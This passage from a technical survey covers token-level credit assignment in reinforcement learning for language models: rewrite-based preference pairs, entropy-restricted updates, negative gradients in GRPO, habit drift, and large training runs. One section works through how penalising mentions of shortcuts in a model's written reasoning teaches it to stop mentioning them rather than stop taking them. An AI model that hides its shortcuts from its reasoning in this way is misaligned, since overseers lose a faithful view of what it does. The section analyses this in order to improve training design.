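CH-Wang and colleagues used the marks to make preference pairs rather than token rewards. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its own responses, fixing one disliked passage at a time, and trained it to prefer each new version to the previous one. The two versions in a pair differ mainly in one place, so the comparison shows which words mattered. The table gives Elo ratings from 263 human comparisons, where higher is better.

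| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Two sampled responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and version with the first fix | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version and the next | 1,303 | 1634 |

Most of the gain came from comparing the original with a full rewrite, which differ in many places. Breaking the rewrite into single fixes added only a small gain, which wasn't statistically significant. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from better responses to learn from, and much less from more precise credit. Unlike the model trained on sampled pairs, the models trained on rewrites had first learned to imitate the final versions. That step didn't raise the Elo rating by itself, but it makes the comparison less direct.

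A model can also learn to mark text. In *Text2Grad* (2025), a reward model writes a critique and highlights the passages that the critique refers to. Human evaluators accepted its highlights in 82% of cases on UltraFeedback and 86% on a summarisation dataset. Evaluators can accept most highlights even though agreement among annotators was negligible, because accepting a reasonable mark is much easier than choosing the same one independently.

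### Finer credit or added information

He and colleagues object that papers on token rewards don't show whether their methods work because they assign credit more finely or because the new reward adds information. This is a serious question because their theorem shows that, for a fixed total reward, a score for the whole response already gives the right gradient on average.

*CoCA* (2026) scores a response on several rubric criteria and divides each criterion's credit among the tokens that seem relevant to it. It finds these tokens by comparing the policy's next-token probabilities with and without the criterion in its context. If a response is clearer than average but less accurate, the two advantages may cancel when combined into one that all tokens share, leaving no update. *CoCA* can still reinforce the clear passages and penalise the inaccurate ones, but only because it has a separate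 score for each criterion, which a single preference wouldn't provide.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) controls for this by giving both methods the same advantages for each reward and changing only how they are divided among tokens. The targeted division had the best average on all three tasks and all six models. Programs can check the rewards for these tasks, which include writing database queries, so the result may not carry over to human preferences. The closest tests for human preferences are RTO's comparison with DDPO and DATC's shuffled weights. Both weaken the objection by suggesting that it matters which tokens receive the credit.

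The objection also applies differently to RTO and DATC. If PPO uses full returns, dividing a fixed total among tokens, as RTO does, can help only by reducing noise. DATC multiplies the advantages by weights that depend on the response, which changes the average gradient. The theorem by He and colleagues doesn't cover this change, and more samples wouldn't make DATC and GRPO equivalent.

Human annotators' marks would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one model to predict the marks from the text so far, use it to score new responses, and compare four training signals.

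| Training signal | What an improvement over the previous row would show |
|---|---|
| Whole-response preferences only | |
| Preferences plus all predicted marks, added into one final score | The marks contain useful extra information |
| The same total, with each mark moved to a random later token | Earlier rewards help even when they are misplaced |
| The same total, with each mark at the passage it refers to | Accurate placement helps |

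Marks would move only to later tokens, because a mark moved earlier could land before the token that caused the mistake, and that token's return would then leave the mark out. With full returns, the last three signals have the same average gradient, so any differences between them should shrink as the number of responses per prompt grows. The final judges should be people who didn't make the marks, since a language-model judge could share the reward model's preferences.

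## Observations of trained models and large training runs

Measurements of trained models suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes what a model writes at points where probability was already spread across several possible next tokens. The updates also reach tokens that didn't affect the score, including correct steps in wrong answers and habits that appear alongside useful ones without helping. Large training runs have succeeded both with one advantage shared by all tokens in a response and with a value network, so both methods are feasible, but these runs don't establish which is better.

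### Uncertain tokens

Researchers usually measure a model's uncertainty at a prefix by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

$$H(s) = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\log\pi(v \mid s).$$

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at each position in over a million tokens of reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote about AIME problems. At about half the positions the entropy was below 0.01, where 0 means that one token is certain. At a fifth of them it was above 0.672, which is close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (ln 2, or 0.69). The most uncertain positions often held connecting words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", while the least uncertain held word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas.

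They then trained three Qwen3 base models on maths problems with DAPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. In one version, only the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each batch contributed to the update. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and average response length.

| Base model | All tokens | Most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7%, 4,022 tokens | 54.2%, 5,508 tokens |
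| Qwen3-14B | 61.4%, 4,752 tokens | 64.4%, 7,628 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6%, 5,849 tokens | 70.7%, 7,227 tokens |

The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% instead of 45.6%. It also did better on coding problems, although it had trained only on maths. When the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the other 80% of tokens instead, its accuracy fell substantially.

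The restriction does so little harm partly because likely tokens have small true advantages. At any prefix, the true advantages, weighted by probability, average to zero. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the true advantage of a token with probability 0.99 is therefore at most about 0.01 in size. A shared advantage might give that token +0.5 or −0.5. Setting its advantage to zero is much more accurate, and doesn't require a value network or sampling extra continuations.

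Likely tokens have very small gradients, so an ordinary update already acts mainly on the uncertain positions. This helps explain why dropping the other tokens from the update does little harm, but not why it raises accuracy.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training only on the most uncertain tokens helps the model explore. Entropy stayed higher during training with the top 20% of tokens than with 10%, 50% or all of them. Their explanation is plausible, but responses also became 24–61% longer, and longer reasoning could account for some of the gain. Comparing models at equal response length would help separate the effects of exploration and length. Training on a random 20% of tokens would also show how much of the gain depends on choosing the uncertain ones.

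The result may not hold for all models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the restricted version also did better, but only after the model had learned to imitate solutions from a larger Qwen model. Both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that Wang and colleagues consider the Llama result less convincing.

Guo and colleagues' experiments with grade-school maths, described earlier, also improved GRPO by skipping likely tokens. But they chose which tokens to skip by each token's probability, whereas this method chooses positions by their entropy. If a model gives one token a 99% probability but samples a different one, Guo and colleagues' method keeps the sampled token in the update, while the entropy method would usually drop it. These rare tokens have large gradients, which makes them an important source of noise. Because both methods improved training, we can't tell from their results whether such tokens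 should stay in the update.

High entropy doesn't show that a choice matters. A model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities when either would lead to the same answer. Low entropy can identify tokens that probably deserve little credit, but dividing credit among the rest still requires some estimate of their effects.

### Before and after training

Wang and colleagues tested whether training changed which positions were uncertain. They had the trained 14-billion-parameter model answer benchmark questions, then used earlier versions of the model to compute the entropy at every position in those answers. Of the fifth of positions where the trained model was most uncertain, 86.7% were also in the base model's most uncertain fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The overlap with the base model started at 100% and fell mostly in two short periods, between steps 112 and 160 and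 soon after step 800. Entropy changed most at the positions where it started high.

Training can change a model's choices substantially without changing their entropy. If a choice goes from 70% A and 30% B to 30% A and 70% B, its entropy is the same, but the model now usually picks B. One different choice early in a response can also change everything after it. A more direct comparison would compute the log-ratio of each token's probabilities under the trained and base models, which the KL penalty also uses. Researchers could then run continuations from the tokens that changed most to check whether those tokens affect the score.

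The changes to the weights also follow a simple pattern. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied eight models and seven training algorithms, and found that a single component of the weight update recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This component has rank 1, which means that for a weight matrix $W$ and a layer's input $h$, it has the form

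$$\Delta W = \sigma\,u v^\top, \qquad \Delta W\,h = \sigma\,(v \cdot h)\,u.$$

The layer's output always shifts along the same direction $u$, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches $v$. The component also changed almost linearly during training. Extrapolating it from an early part of the run made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept over 96% of the performance.

A change this simple can still alter probabilities at thousands of positions, because the model uses the same weights for every token. The finding therefore doesn't show which tokens the update affects.

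### Correct steps in wrong answers

A shared negative advantage penalises every token in a wrong answer, including those in its correct steps. Correct answers to the same prompt can offset this penalty. As in DPO, the effects can cancel exactly on an opening that right and wrong responses share, but not after the responses diverge.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each maths question and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. For each question, they started from the original weights, made one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses.

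The log-probability often increased only slightly, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it fell for a sizeable share of the questions. Deng and colleagues call this effect lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the negative advantages, the log-probability increased much more on average, and several times as much for many of the questions that had improved least.

The increases tended to be smallest when a wrong response was almost right or had the right answer in the wrong format. One question was how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong response listed all the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it left out 29 and gave 8 instead of 9. Its shared penalty also applied to the correct list of primes.

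We can see how a penalty on one response reaches another by looking at the model's output layer. Let $h_k$ be the layer's input at token $k$ of a correct response, and let $e_k$ be the prediction error, which is a vector with 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, minus the model's probabilities. With $h'_j$ and $e'_j$ defined in the same way for token $j$ of a wrong response, the inner product of the two tokens' gradients is

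$$(e_k \cdot e'_j)\,(h_k \cdot h'_j).$$

If this is positive, lowering the probability of the wrong response's token also lowers the probability of the correct response's token. It is often positive when both responses take a similar step in a similar context. The same overlap helps when the advantage is positive, because learning from one correct response then makes similar ones more likely.

Deng and colleagues derive a score from such products and show that it helps identify the affected questions. With the DeepSeek model, five of the ten highest-scoring questions were also among the ten with the smallest increases, out of 57 questions. About two would be expected by chance.

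*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to agents that use tools, where tool output affects later predictions but gets no update of its own. Likelihood again falls more when wrong responses resemble correct ones. It also falls more when the model gave the wrong responses a low probability, because their prediction errors are larger. The error on the sampled token's logit is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9.

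To reduce the effect, Deng and colleagues weaken the penalty on the tokens in wrong responses where it most lowers the probability of correct responses. In the question about primes, these tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection". In the test with one update, this worked better than removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after full training runs.

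| Model | GRPO | Selective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | 36.3% |

All five averages improved, but this is weaker evidence of better accuracy than it seems. The 3-billion-parameter model's 2.4-point gain comes almost entirely from solving six more problems on the two smallest benchmarks, one on AIME and five on AMC. Its score rose by 0.4 points on one of the other three benchmarks and fell by 1.0 and 3.1 points on the remaining two. The average weights all benchmarks equally, so each AMC problem affects it far more than a problem from a larger benchmark does.

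Removing every negative advantage lowered the average score for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.1% to 39.8%. Penalising wrong answers therefore seems useful overall, even though it also affects correct steps. The log-probability of sampled correct responses is an imperfect measure of harm, because a model can become more accurate while one correct solution becomes less likely, as long as other correct solutions gain more probability than it loses.

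### Habits that accompany high scores

Training can also make a habit more common because the habit tends to appear in high-scoring responses. For example, a model might solve a problem by algebra half the time and by trial and error the other half. Suppose algebra succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 40% for trial and error, and the model ends 90% of its algebra solutions with "as required", but only 10% of its trial-and-error solutions. The phrase comes after the answer and doesn't affect the score.

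Solutions with the phrase succeed 76% of the time, and those without it 44%. If training raises the use of algebra to 90% of solutions, the phrase will appear in 82% of solutions instead of 50%, even if its probability after each method stays the same. Perfect token-level credit would have the same effect, because it would correctly reinforce the choice of algebra, and the phrase is more common in solutions that use algebra.

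On average, a shared advantage does not further raise the phrase's probability, just as it did not raise that of the irrelevant second token in the earlier two-token example. But a training run uses a limited number of samples. In a batch with four algebra solutions, there is a 66% chance that all four contain the phrase. If they all succeed, the update makes the phrase more likely after algebra, and only the less frequent batches that include a solution without it can correct this. The phrase's probability can therefore drift in either direction during a particular run. Exact token-level advantages would prevent this source of drift, because the phrase would get an advantage of zero in every sample. Updates to other tokens could still change its probability through the shared weights.

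The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives an exact rule for how the rate of a habit changes. Let $\eta = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty, and let $\pi_\eta$ be the best policy for that value. Increasing $\eta$ changes the log-probability of a response at a rate equal to its score minus the average score. If a fraction $q$ of responses have the habit, then

$$\frac{dq}{d\eta} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(h, R) = q(1-q)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid h=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h=0]\big),$$

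where $h$ is now 1 for a response with the habit and 0 otherwise. In the example, the initial rate of change is 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08. It depends only on how common the habit is and how much higher the responses with it score. The reason for the difference in score doesn't matter.

This rule is idealised, since a real model can't change the probability of each response separately. The change in a habit's rate also depends on how much the gradients of different responses overlap, as in the products above. A habit that never occurs in scored responses could still become more common because an update changed the probability of similar text.

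Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The group developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it on several models and training pipelines. The aim is to compare and test explanations that have been mostly qualitative so far. Apollo Research is particularly interested in misaligned traits, because a developer who knows which pressure causes such a trait can try to remove that pressure.

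The right intervention depends on why the phrase "as required" is spreading. If a reward model gives extra points for it, developers can correct the reward model. They could test for this by deleting the phrase from finished solutions and scoring them again. If the phrase spreads only because it is associated with algebra, and algebra works better, deleting it will leave every score unchanged, and an accurate scorer won't stop the spread. Developers would then have to penalise the phrase directly or break its association with algebra in the training data. More samples or better token-level credit would mainly help with random drift.

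### A penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can also train the wrong behaviour if the scorer reads tokens it was meant to ignore. For example, developers might want to penalise the shortcuts a model takes, but accidentally apply the penalty to its written reasoning. The model can then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Suppose the scorer subtracts 1 when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, but doesn't detect shortcuts otherwise. If the model mentions half the shortcuts it takes, the expected penalty for taking one is 0.5, and the gradient on the logit for mentioning it is 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25. If training lowers the chance of a mention to 10%, the expected penalty falls to 0.1. The pressure to avoid shortcuts therefore weakens as the model learns not to mention them.

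If the scorer instead detects shortcuts from the model's actions, mentioning a shortcut doesn't change the score, which removes the direct incentive to leave it out. But a shared advantage applies to the whole response, including any reasoning the scorer didn't read, so random drift or overlap with other tokens could still change what the model writes there.

### DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.2

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known evidence that a shared advantage can work for long reasoning. Its developers first trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, and used it to seed reasoning behaviour for the full run. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes four stages in the main model's training: fine-tuning on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fine-tuning on selected samples, and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

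The reinforcement learning took 140,000 GPU-hours, about 5% as many as pretraining. So a strong base model can learn useful reasoning with moderate compute even if every token in a response gets the same credit. But the other training stages also contributed to the final model, and the result doesn't show how well the same model would have learned with an accurate value network.

Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training. Lambert estimates that Reflection AI's Beam, released in October 2026, used about 7.1 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, more than 1.7 times as many as for pretraining. The run sampled over 100 million responses. A run of this size can average out much of the noise from a shared advantage, but its developers could also use some of the compute to estimate credit more precisely.

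Lambert thinks reinforcement learning at the frontier is mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput, and that the learning signal comes mainly from work on the data. Developers therefore have a good reason to prefer a simple method, even if the model learns less from each response. This makes GRPO's popularity only weak evidence that giving every token in a response the same advantage is the best way to assign credit.

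In June 2026, Z.ai went back to using a value network when training GLM-5.2 on long tasks. Comparing several complete attempts at one task takes a lot of compute when each attempt is long, while a value network can provide a baseline for a single attempt. Value networks are evidently practical at scale despite the earlier difficulties with them.

Neither run isolates the effect of credit assignment. They used different base models, training data, tasks, software and compute, any of which could affect the results. Developers also tend to publish the runs that succeeded, so a successful model doesn't show how often its method fails. Even if the developers had changed only the credit assignment method, a single run with each method wouldn't show how much of the result came from chance.

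Developers could compare the methods fairly by training the same checkpoint with each one, using the same tasks and total compute, including the compute for the value network. They would need several runs of each method to measure random variation. At the scale of Beam, four full runs of each method, eight in total, would take about 57 million GPU-hours. If each run used 1% of Beam's budget for reinforcement learning, all eight would take about 0.57 million. Such short runs could show which method learns faster at first, but they could miss a collapse that happens only after thousands of updates.
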